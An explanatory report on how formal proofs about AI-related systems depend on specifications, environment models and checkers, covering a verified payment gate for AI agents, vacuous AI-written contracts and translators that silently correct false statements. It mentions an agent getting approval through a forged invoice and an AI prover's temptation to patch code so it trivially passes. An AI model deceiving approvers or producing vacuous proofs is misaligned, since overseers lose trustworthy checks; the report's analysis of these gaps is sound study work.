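# Who audits the specification and who audits the verifier: trust and governance in formally verified safety systems

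## What a proof of safety establishes and what it leaves to trust

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, checked by a computer, to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have applied it to operating system kernels, compilers (the programs that turn source code into machine instructions), the software of a Mars lander and the control systems of nuclear plants. In the past few years, researchers have also proposed using it to make AI systems safe, and a growing body of work applies it to the software through which AI models act on the world.

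A proof of safety covers every input within the scope of its statement, not just the inputs that testers thought to try. But the statement is a formal claim about a mathematical description of the program. Somebody still has to judge whether the statement captures what people need, whether the tool that accepted the proof works, and whether the computer running the program matches the description. If only the people who built the system can judge these things, the proof gives outsiders much less assurance than the word "proof" suggests.

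### The parts of the claim

A *specification* is a statement in a formal language of what a system must or must not do. The *implementation* is the program that ought to obey it. Verification engineers usually reason about a model of the code, a mathematical object that should behave as the program does, and they pair it with an *environment model*, which describes whatever surrounds the program: the processor, the operating system, the users, sometimes the physical world. A *proof* is a chain of logical steps from these descriptions to the specification. A *verifier* is any program that decides whether the system meets its specification. Logicians write the resulting claim as

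E, M ⊨ φ

which reads "in environment E, system M satisfies specification φ". The claim is conditional on E. Where the real surroundings depart from E, the proof stays valid and has no bearing on what happens.

Many of the proofs discussed here come from proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. In these programs, a person or an AI model writes a proof, and a small component called the proof kernel accepts or rejects it. Some verifiers also produce a proof certificate, a complete record of the proof that a separate program can check. Certificates matter for auditing because an auditor can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it, even if the writer was a competitor or an AI system with doubtful motives.

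### A payment gate

Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that operates software tools on its own, pay the company's invoices. Any payment above £1,000 needs human approval. Between the agent and the bank the company places a small program, the gate. For each proposed payment p, the gate consults a list S of approved payments:

```
gate(S, p):
    if amount(p) ≤ 1000:   pay
    else if p is in S:     pay
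    else:                  hold
```

The specification is

∀S ∀p: (gate(S, p) = pay ∧ amount(p) > 1000) → p ∈ S

The formula means that, for any approved list and any payment, if the gate pays more than £1,000, the payment is on the list. The proof has two cases. If the amount is £1,000 or less, the condition before the arrow is false, so the formula holds trivially. If the amount is larger, the program reaches "pay" only after finding p in S.

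The formula ranges over every payment, so it holds whether the agent is honest, confused or controlled by an attacker. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, built a general method on the same idea. They represent the AI as a procedure with an empty body that may return any action, and prove in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, that the surrounding framework lets through only what the policy permits.

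The company, however, did not want a theorem about a function called *gate*. It wanted no large sum to leave its account without somebody's consent, and getting there takes two further premises:

- **Mediation.** If the bank pays p, the gate returned "pay" for p.
- **Gate.** If the gate returned "pay" for p and amount(p) > 1000, then p is in S.
- **Approval.** If p is in S, a person with authority approved p.
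- *Conclusion.* If the bank pays p and amount(p) > 1000, a person with authority approved p.

The inference is valid, but the machine-checked proof supplies only the premise about the gate. Mediation and approval belong to the environment model, and people have to establish them by other means. Written out in full, the list of things the company is trusting looks like this:

1. The rule is the right rule. As it stands, an agent may pay the same supplier £900 five times in an afternoon, or pay one approved invoice twice.
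2. The amount the gate reads is in pounds and is the amount the bank will transfer.
3. No payment can reach the bank by another route.
4. The list holds only genuine approvals, by people entitled to give them.
5. The mathematical function behaves as the program does.
6. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Faults that let a false statement through, known as soundness bugs, have turned up even in proof kernels.
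7. The compiler translates the program faithfully.
8. The operating system and hardware behave as described, and the machine runs this program and not an older or altered one.

In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used Lean to prove properties of a payment service for AI agents. They call mediation, the requirement that every payment go through the service, the critical obligation of anyone who deploys it, because the proved guarantees fail if a second credential can move money. They also showed that an auditor cannot confirm mediation from the records alone. They constructed pairs of histories with identical visible evidence, one of which also contained a payment that bypassed the service. Any rule restricted to that evidence must give both histories the same verdict. In a companion simulation, the provider captured 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other, while the service's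 view of known payments stayed the same. An auditor of mediation therefore has to inspect credentials, operators and recovery routes.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), another Lean model of authorisation for agents, assumes that whoever issues approvals is honest and does not prove that the approval service keeps its ledger correctly. On item 2, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats the connection between the checked statement and the actual call as a separate requirement from the soundness of the checker. For example, the service of Nandi and colleagues has to reject a signed $200 checkout that arrives with separate data giving the price as $1, but the closure theorem does not cover that safeguard.

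Amazon's cloud division also released a commercial gate for general use in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks each against rules written in Cedar, a formal language. The manual, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, contains a small error of the kind covered in item 1. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the formal rule permits only amounts below 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. This error does little harm because the rule is stricter than the requirement. But the product's automated analysis, as AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes it, looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or conflict with one another, so those checks would miss a consistent rule with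 the wrong boundary.

### The chain from intent to machine

The eight items fall along a chain from what somebody wants to what a machine does. Different people usually make different links, and each link needs a different kind of examination.

| Link | Usual maker | What an auditor would have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The company, its customers, a regulator | What harm the rule should prevent, and who had a say in it |
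| Specification | A verification engineer, or an AI model translating from English | The formula against the intent, especially at its boundaries |
| Model of the code | The same engineer, or a translation tool | Whether the model and the source code behave alike |
| Proof | A proof engineer or an AI prover | Gaps and extra axioms; a machine can check the steps |
| Checker | The developers of a proof assistant or solver | Whether it can accept a false statement, and whether a second checker agrees |
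| Compiled program | The developer's build team, using someone else's compiler | Whether the binary file comes from the source code in the proof |
| Running machine | The operator, a cloud provider, chip makers | Whether this binary is in service, whether anything can bypass it, how the hardware fails |

An engineer writes the environment model alongside the specification, and the model may or may not be true of the running machine. An independent auditor here means a person or body that did not build the link it examines and does not rely on the builder for the verdict.

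Engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved, including the specification. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for a family of cryptographic proof systems, notes that a misstated theorem passes the kernel "while establishing nothing". The survey adds that two verification efforts can rest on very different assumptions, and a comparison of actual projects supports this.

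seL4 is an operating system kernel with a proof that reaches down to its C code and, on some processors, to the binary. In seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* its developers list what remains: about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, correct hardware, and devices that do not overwrite the kernel's memory. Where the proof extends to the binary, the compiler drops off the list. Contrast *From Rocq to Metal* (2026), which describes firmware for a device that signs financial transactions. There the proof covers a model of the application's logic, and the trusted base takes in the extraction mechanism, two compilers, a virtual machine and the code that talks to the hardware. Both projects can fairly call themselves formally verified. A buyer who hears only the label has no way of telling them apart.

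The proof itself needs the least human attention. *Pre-QED* (2026) discusses OSS-Verify, a project whose proofs typically run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq and need essentially no manual review, provided that the checker is sound and the formal model of the processor and operating system is faithful. The project takes its definition of correct behaviour from existing test programs called fuzz harnesses, and *Pre-QED* questions whether these suit the purpose. Reviewers mainly need to read the statement being proved rather than the proof. For verified cryptographic code in Rust, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reduces the reviewer's work to three questions that a proof checker's kernel cannot answer: whether the formal specification is right, whether the proved properties are the right ones for this code, and what trust assumptions the results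 rely on.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for applying these methods to AI is called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. It should cover every future effect relevant to safety and err on the side of caution where feasible. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. It should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally reached by collective deliberation. The *verifier* supplies a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. This guarantee may be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

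The framework's world model is E and its specification is φ, so the parts to audit are the same. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component on a scale. World models run from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (safety in all possible worlds), with full audit by human domain experts at Level 3. Specifications run from 0 to 7, where 7 would encode everything humans might want in every context. Verifiers run from 0 to 10, and strong guarantees need at least Level 8. The payment gate's world model is two sentences about banks and approvers. Its specification is hand-written and covers one limited property, which is Level 3. Its formal proof is Level 9, and arguably 10 because a person can read it in a minute.

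Dalrymple and colleagues expect openness to outside scrutiny to be one of the main benefits. Regulators and the public could challenge the assumptions, and parties who distrust each other could rely on the certificates, much as states rely on inspections under nuclear treaties. This seems right for the certificate, which anyone can recheck on their own computer. The argument applies poorly to the world model, because its auditors need to know about the subject being modeled, such as banks, viruses or traffic, and they may disagree.

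### Dickson's objection

The best-known criticism concerns the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are out of reach in the near term, because proofs work on systems of symbols, and no complete set of symbolic rules exists for physics, chemistry or biology. For bridges and drones, engineers get estimates of failure rates rather than guarantees.

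Dickson uses the Perseverance Mars lander as a test case. Engineers used a verification tool to show that its onboard software would not fail through internal bugs. By one analysis, software and programming faults account for roughly a fifth of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect verification would not reduce the other four-fifths. Biology is harder to verify than software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest screening DNA sequences for harmful uses before a machine synthesises them. Dickson answers that precisely predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating some 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading effort in 2022 simulated one minimal cell for twenty minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but favours using AI to write verified software.

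Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both proposals that Dickson criticises, replied that engineers would design systems so that proofs about them are feasible, and that nobody intends to verify arbitrary systems. He said a DNA synthesiser would not need to predict harm, because it could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a governing body, and its hardware could erase its own keys on detecting tampering. He added that bridges stand for centuries because engineers follow precise design rules, and that software could prove that a design follows them. Another participant objected that a designer who wanted a bridge to fall could follow the rules and still make it fall. Omohundro conceded that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and took this as a reason for more formal proof.

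A commenter on Dickson's post objected that it attacked a straw man, since Dalrymple and colleagues had named narrower goals, such as synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The objection has some merit, but the narrower goal also changes what is being proved. A machine that provably obeys a list of signatures is only as safe as the list, and a committee, rather than a simulation, now has to judge what is harmful.

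Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They write that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also represent its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. But with ε at one in a thousand, that bound falls to about 90 per cent after a hundred steps and 37 per cent after a thousand. In the discussion under the post, Dickson responded to probabilistic guarantees by saying that a 1 per cent chance of producing a bioweapon is not an interesting guarantee.

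One of Dickson's points does not depend on biology and also applies to the payment gate. A valid proof about some machine does not establish that it describes the machine a person is actually using. Checking that would take access to the hardware, the source code and the tools that built it. Dickson sees no way for a user to check this for a service reached over a network, and concludes that such guarantees need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Omohundro's tamper-detecting hardware is a proposed answer, but its buyers would still have to trust whoever makes and certifies it.

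### What people have proved by late 2026

In practice, most work has been on software, where the two sides agree. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes the use of CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles, in a control platform for nuclear plants. For software built around AI systems, Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, and describe this as the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. A pipeline of language models wrote the specification, the formal model and the proof, with a barrier between stages to stop it from writing specifications that just restated the code. Dickson had expected AI to help with proving and much less with modelling and specification. AI models now draft all three, and it remains unclear who checks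 the drafts.

The link between the model and the running program remains weak in much of this work. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) proves in Rocq that a governance layer constrains every program an agent runs, assuming that the deployed software implements the model. It supports that assumption with a test of more than 70,000 random sequences, which found no disagreement. Nandi and colleagues checked six recorded histories of their Python service, 64 steps in all, against the Lean model. These tests are respectable, but they don't prove that the software matches the model, and the guarantee for the deployed system can be no stronger than the tests.

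Proofs about neural networks themselves cover narrow properties of small networks, typically a relation between inputs and outputs. Nobody has proved that a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable systems, is honest or harmless in general. One obstacle is size, and another is that nobody has stated either property as a formula that could be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" has contested edge cases, and that a rule against giving advice the AI believes harmful would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This worst-case result does not rule out systems designed to be easy to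 verify, but frontier models are not designed that way.

Moon and Varshney therefore exclude truthfulness and non-deception from the scope of their method. The same gap exists in the payment gate. If an agent obtains the approver's signature by showing them a forged invoice for £40,000, it has satisfied the formula and the gate will pay.

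## How a specification can be wrong while the proof is valid

The forged invoice gets past the payment gate because the requirement asks for an approval without requiring that the approver be informed. Specifications also go wrong in much cruder ways, and researchers can count how often now that AI models write them in bulk.

Most program verifiers take the specification as a *contract*. Its precondition P describes the inputs the program has to handle, and its postcondition Q describes what must hold of the output. The verifier then tries to prove

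{P} C {Q}

which means that whenever program C starts on an input satisfying P and finishes, its output satisfies Q. The definition leaves two easy ways to succeed. If no input satisfies P, the claim holds whatever C does. If every output satisfies Q, it again holds whatever C does. Either way the proof is *vacuous*: it is valid, and it constrains nothing.

### Contracts that let the wrong program through

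*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dafny program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification file contains a good definition of "maximum", named MaxCorrect, but the program has no postcondition and never mentions that definition. Dafny accepts the program after checking only that the code is well formed and terminates, because there is no claim about the output to check.

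In another version the program does mention MaxCorrect, but the definition is too weak. Simplified, it looks like this, with `ensures` introducing the postcondition:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums, r) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums) returns (r)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

For the list [5, 3, 7] the program returns 0. Zero is not negative, so the proof goes through.

Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot, because the contract can be long and look demanding. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. One problem concerns an infinite word that repeats with a certain minimal period. An early formal version, since corrected, mistranslated "minimal" so that no word could satisfy the hypotheses. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the result without doing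 any combinatorics. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a similar case about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals. The formal version had passed a check that translated it back into ordinary language, and only a later review of the proof showed that two of its hypotheses could not both be true.

The same thing could happen to the payment gate. Suppose its environment model assumed in one place that every payment has exactly one approver, and in another that every payment above £1,000 has two. No payment above £1,000 could satisfy both assumptions, so an engineer could prove anything about these payments, which are the only ones the rule covers.

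A precondition can also be merely too narrow. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires the list to be strictly increasing, so a proof against it would not cover lists with repeated numbers, which the task allows.

Sometimes a contract is substantive but omits a necessary clause. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return a shortest list from a collection S. The contract requires the answer r to have the minimum length but omits the condition r ∈ S. If S contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract permits [9], which has the right length but is not in S.

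In all these cases, somebody could find the mistake by comparing the formula closely enough with the written requirement. That comparison would not help with an agent that sends ten payments of £999. The formula faithfully translates the company's rule, but the rule poorly stated what the company wanted, so £9,990 still leaves the account without anybody's consent. The studies below could hardly have counted failures of this kind, because they judge correctness against a written requirement, or against tests and reference answers based on one.

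### What "verified" meant in one pipeline

Vempaty and colleagues build a system called VCG, in which language models write specifications, code and proofs in Dafny. Before launching it they found that roughly 27 per cent of the components Dafny had accepted had no postcondition that referred to the specification. They treat this figure as provisional, because confirming it would take the original records. The finding led them to divide "verified" into three properties, which they call surfaces:

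- Surface A is verifier acceptance: the tool reports no errors.
- Surface B is syntactic specification binding: the claim that the tool proved refers to the specification.
- Surface C is semantic specification fidelity: the specification captures what the user asked for.

Their test for binding is a short formula. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the postconditions of a method, S its specification, Preds(S) the names of the predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that occur in Eᵢ. The method passes if

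n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S): p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

The test checks whether at least one of the method's postconditions mentions something the specification defines. It reads only the program text and takes under ten milliseconds per component.

They applied it to a pipeline that Li and colleagues published in 2025, which uses Dafny as an intermediate step towards Python. They reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks came from three collections of short programming problems.

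| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by the verifier | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs bound to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The drop from 99.1 to 1.9 per cent is large, but failing the binding test does not show that a proof is empty, as Vempaty and colleagues point out. A method that should double its input may carry the postcondition r = 2x, which states the task completely, and still fail because it uses no name from the specification file. An empty specification can also pass if it uses a named predicate that is always true. The third row of the table is better evidence of emptiness. About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition at all, so Dafny had proved no general claim about their output.

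The prompt is the likely cause. The worked example that Li and colleagues give the model has no postcondition, and it comes with a test program whose expected results Dafny assumes during verification and checks only at run time. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate, not the pipeline, which worked as its designers intended.

VCG rejects any component that fails the binding test. Among programs built entirely from components it accepted as verified, 124 of 1,080 (11.5 per cent) still failed hidden tests on a Rust version of the MBPP problems, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.8 per cent) on the LeetCode part of a benchmark called VeriContest. The proofs should have ruled out these failures if the specifications, Dafny's translation to Rust, the test harness and the expected answers were all correct. The experiment does not separate these possible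 causes, so the percentages are only a proxy for the rate of bad specifications.

These figures could also be too low, since a program can pass every test and still have a poor contract. Of the 1,316 LeetCode programs that had a proof and passed every test, only 535 (40.7 per cent) passed a stricter set of checks, which includes running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Most of the others presumably failed because of their contracts, since their code and proofs had already passed.

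### How often AI models write the wrong specification

Agarwal and colleagues measured this directly using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. They asked models to write only each problem's precondition and postcondition in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A specification passed if it accepted valid inputs and correct outputs and rejected invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the test cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors devised to break one another's solutions.

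The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 77.8 per cent of the problems, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex at 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 51.1 per cent. Three open models scored between 21 and 26 per cent. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent if Agarwal and colleagues had tested only whether its specifications accepted what they should. On nearly a fifth of the problems, its only mistake was to accept something wrong, which is the kind of mistake that allows a verifier to certify a bad program. Among the problems for which this model wrote a wrong specification, they could compare 187 with its ordinary programming. It solved 153 of those in Python, so the difficulty of the problems alone does not explain its failures.

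AI judges are an easy substitute for such tests, but they can miss errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex graded its own specifications, it passed 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong (25.7 per cent). This result comes from one model judging its own work, so the rate may differ for other judges.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger study of 13,716 Verus files, generated for 762 tasks using four workflows and five models. For each file that the verifier accepted, they checked whether the contract was trivial, whether it handled concrete examples correctly, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3 per cent of the accepted files passed all three checks. The rest are not necessarily defective, because the third check needs a successful proof, and Verus can fail to prove a true equivalence. The check on concrete examples gives a firmer figure, and it rejected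 23.6 per cent of the accepted files. Across workflows and models, a higher acceptance rate did not consistently go with more correct contracts.

Screening picked out 61 reference contracts for review, and the reviewers marked 36 as candidate defects. One lacked a guarantee. After Wang and colleagues restored it, ten of the eleven generated contracts that had failed against that reference contract turned out to be equivalent to the corrected version.

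#### Formal statements of mathematics

Researchers have studied *autoformalisation*, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language by an AI model, most closely in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on GPT-5.2 to write 227 statements from university textbooks in Lean, without proofs. Lean compiled 87.2 per cent of the results, meaning they were well-formed, but two AI judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7 per cent. Three human reviewers then examined all 67 statements that had compiled but that the judges had rejected, and by majority they confirmed 54 as real errors. These errors account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates.

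In one error, a condition was meant to apply to every loop in a region of the complex plane, but the Lean version introduced the loop and never used it, so the condition was always true. The agent could submit a draft to Lean, read the error messages and try again. This process probably encourages such mistakes, because one way to remove an error message is to drop the part of the statement that causes it. Across the agent's configurations, the feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but the share that the judges accepted by only 27.2.

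Newer models seem to do much better on this material. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt and no tools, produced statements that compiled 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83.3 per cent of the statements for each. An AI review of the 54 rejections put only four down to the translators and most of the rest down to the judge. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula. If a share e of a system's statements is wrong, and the judge passes a share m of wrong statements and rejects a share f of right ones, then the proportion of its rejections that are real errors is

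e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

When m and f are both 10 per cent and 30 per cent of the statements are wrong, 79 per cent of the judge's rejections identify real errors. If only 1 per cent of the statements are wrong, that share falls to 8 per cent. So if the translator improves that much and the judge stays the same, most of the statements it rejects will be correct.

The improvement may be overstated, because Opus 5.5 helped review its own rejections, both models may have seen the textbooks in training, and nobody checked the statements the judge accepted. Agarwal and colleagues also did not test either model on program specifications, where the requirement is usually less tidy than a textbook theorem.

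#### Translators that correct the source

All of these studies start from requirements that are mostly correct. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested what happens when the source contains a mistake. A faithful translator should turn a false claim into a false formula, so that somebody can still find the mistake. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors, and had a language model make a slight change to each step that made it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove and to refute every translation. If the prover proved the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected the mistake.

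In one example, the step relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5. A translator called Kimina correctly made x a real number in the original version, but made it a natural number in the altered version, where 51 replaced 45. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false conclusion followed from it.

All four systems trained specifically for translation had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at translating true steps, was also the most likely to correct false ones. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so considerably less. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training on statements with correct proofs teaches a translator to produce provable statements rather than faithful ones. Their method can show that a translator is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, since a system that wrote 0 = 0 for every true step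 and 0 = 1 for every false one would get a perfect score.

Silent correction may be useful for a theorem prover, but for a safety rule it means that the machine enforces a formula that differs from the document the managers approved, and the proof does not reveal the difference.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the problem is not only due to the quality of present models. In their summary, faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from an imaginary textbook whose author lists polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, with whole-number coefficients. For a particular e, the author defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which the equation pₑ(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1), and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² =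 rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The algebra is trivial. But the remark presupposes that nₑ exists, which is to say that

∃n ∀x₁ … ∀x_k: pₑ(n, x₁, …, x_k) ≠ 0

Bastounis and colleagues hold that if there is no such n, the remark has no faithful translation and the translator must decline. A translator that always answers, and always correctly, would therefore have to settle this question for every e. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that polynomial equations in nine unknowns can encode the behaviour of any computer program. With k at least nine, the question about nₑ is therefore as hard as deciding whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. No algorithm can decide that for all programs, even with an oracle for the halting problem (deciding whether a program stops on a given input). Adding further alternations of "for all" and "there exists" to the definition of nₑ makes the question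 harder, without limit. In precise terms, the slogan means that a translator that handled all of these definitions would have to solve problems beyond every level of this hierarchy.

Lean does not protect against this error here, because its mathematical library assigns default values where a function would otherwise be undefined. For example, the library's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. But a translation that uses the library function gives nₑ = 0 and rₑ = 1, and Lean accepts the proof. A payment gate could fail in the same way. If the formal function amount(p) returned 0 for a payment whose currency it could not read, the gate would pay any sum in that currency, and the theorem about the gate would still be true.

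The impossibility result is narrower than the slogan. It applies to a single translator that must give a definite and correct answer for every sentence in an infinite family. It does not cover a translator that may say "I can't tell" or ask the author, and Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a translator must admit ignorance in many cases.

The result also depends on a strict idea of faithfulness. Without any insight into polynomials, a translator could write the presupposition into the formula by stating that there is a least n with the stated property and that the identity holds for that n. If there is no such n, the formula is false and no sound checker will accept a proof of it. This meets Cornish and colleagues' requirement that false claims become false formulas. By that standard, the prover has to settle the uncomputable question instead of the translator. Failure is much less dangerous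 there because the engineer gets no proof instead of a misleading one.

The theorem therefore implies little for a specification that people can read. The payment rule is one formula about amounts and lists, with no unsolved equation hidden in it, and the theorem gives no reason to think that its auditors will misjudge it.

The volume of statements to check is a more immediate obstacle than computability. In spring 2026 a team at Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the team had reported 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as done, but a Lean user who went through the book could not find a single accurate one. The team had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

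The title of their paper refers to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI proved in Lean that solutions can blow up in finite time, and published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose alongside the code. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and make no claim about whether the argument in OpenAI's paper is correct, but they object that the two do not match. In one lemma, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another place, both the bound and its proof method differ. They also show how easily such a mismatch can arise. When a user gave ChatGPT-6 a proof with a wrong factorisation and asked for that argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factorisation.

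*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026) distinguishes comparing two statements from comparing two arguments, which is much harder. Mathematicians care about the argument because they want to understand why a theorem holds and to reuse the method. A company that buys a verified payment gate can ignore the argument if the checker is sound. It still needs the statement, which it will usually get from the supplier's documentation rather than the formula. If the documentation stated the bound with four derivatives and the proved theorem needed five, the proof would still be valid, but the buyer would be relying on something that nobody had proved.

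## How a specification can be audited, and who decides what it should say

Outsiders can compare a proved theorem with its description only if the maker publishes the theorem. In October 2026 Anthropic and a verification start-up called Theorem did this for part of a large project, and in November researchers at the National University of Singapore published a critique of what the theorems cover.

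### Fuzz tests as specifications

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project is OSS-Verify, whose specifications come from the libraries' existing fuzz harnesses. A *fuzz harness* is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library's functions. Testing services run it over and over with random bytes and watch for crashes. *Pre-QED*, the Singapore critique, sets out how the project turned these tests into theorems:

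1. A compiler turns the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. In C and C++ code it also inserts checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
2. The pipeline combines this program with Theorem's formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of the theorem by hand.
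3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and the kernel checks it.
4. If Claude runs into a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program.

Patching creates a temptation, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every one. For a compiled program B, the finished theorem amounts to

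∀x ∀e: size(x) < 64 MB → B exits normally on input x in environment e

where e ranges over every operating-system response and memory layout that the model allows.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude covered 239 harnesses in a few weeks. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which need inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that one of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat that is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

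The model covers only single-threaded RISC-V programs with a fixed memory budget of 64 MB. Anyone can raise the memory bound by regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof. RISC-V is much less common than x86, but the restriction to it may not last. About a week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 Linux program.

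The restriction to crashes matters more, because a payment program that sends money to the wrong account need not crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) states that bugs that break the unwritten rules of how a program should behave rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some harnesses do check more, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and the proofs then cover that too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to RFC 1950. RFC 1950 is a public standard, so neither company chose what the code should do in that case.

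Anthropic published the trusted components, the specifications it could not prove, and the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and invited others to verify them. *Pre-QED* counts 32 libraries with public proofs. By that count, outsiders cannot rerun the checker for the other 91.

Reusing harnesses helps auditors. A harness is ordinary code, usually short, and it was written before anyone attempted a proof, so the AI that wrote the proof had no chance to weaken it.

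### The handle that is read twice

A harness written for testing typically calls the library's functions in one fixed order with fixed arguments. *Pre-QED* illustrates the consequence with an invented library that lets a program open a stream of bytes, read it in pieces and close it. A record called a handle stores the length of the stream (cap) and how far reading has got (pos). In simplified form, the read function is

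```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos ≥ h.cap: return 0
    if len > h.cap: len := h.cap      // should use h.cap − h.pos
    copy len bytes from position h.pos into buffer
    h.pos := h.pos + len
```

A program reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream, then requests another 40. Only 24 bytes remain, but the function compares the request with the total length instead of the remainder. It therefore allows the read and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream. Those bytes could contain any data, including a password.

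The fuzz harness opens a handle, reads once into a 64-byte buffer and closes the handle. On a first read the position is 0, so the total and the remainder are equal and the mistake has no effect. The theorem about this harness holds for every input up to 64 MB, but a program that reads twice, as the library's design allows, can still leak memory.

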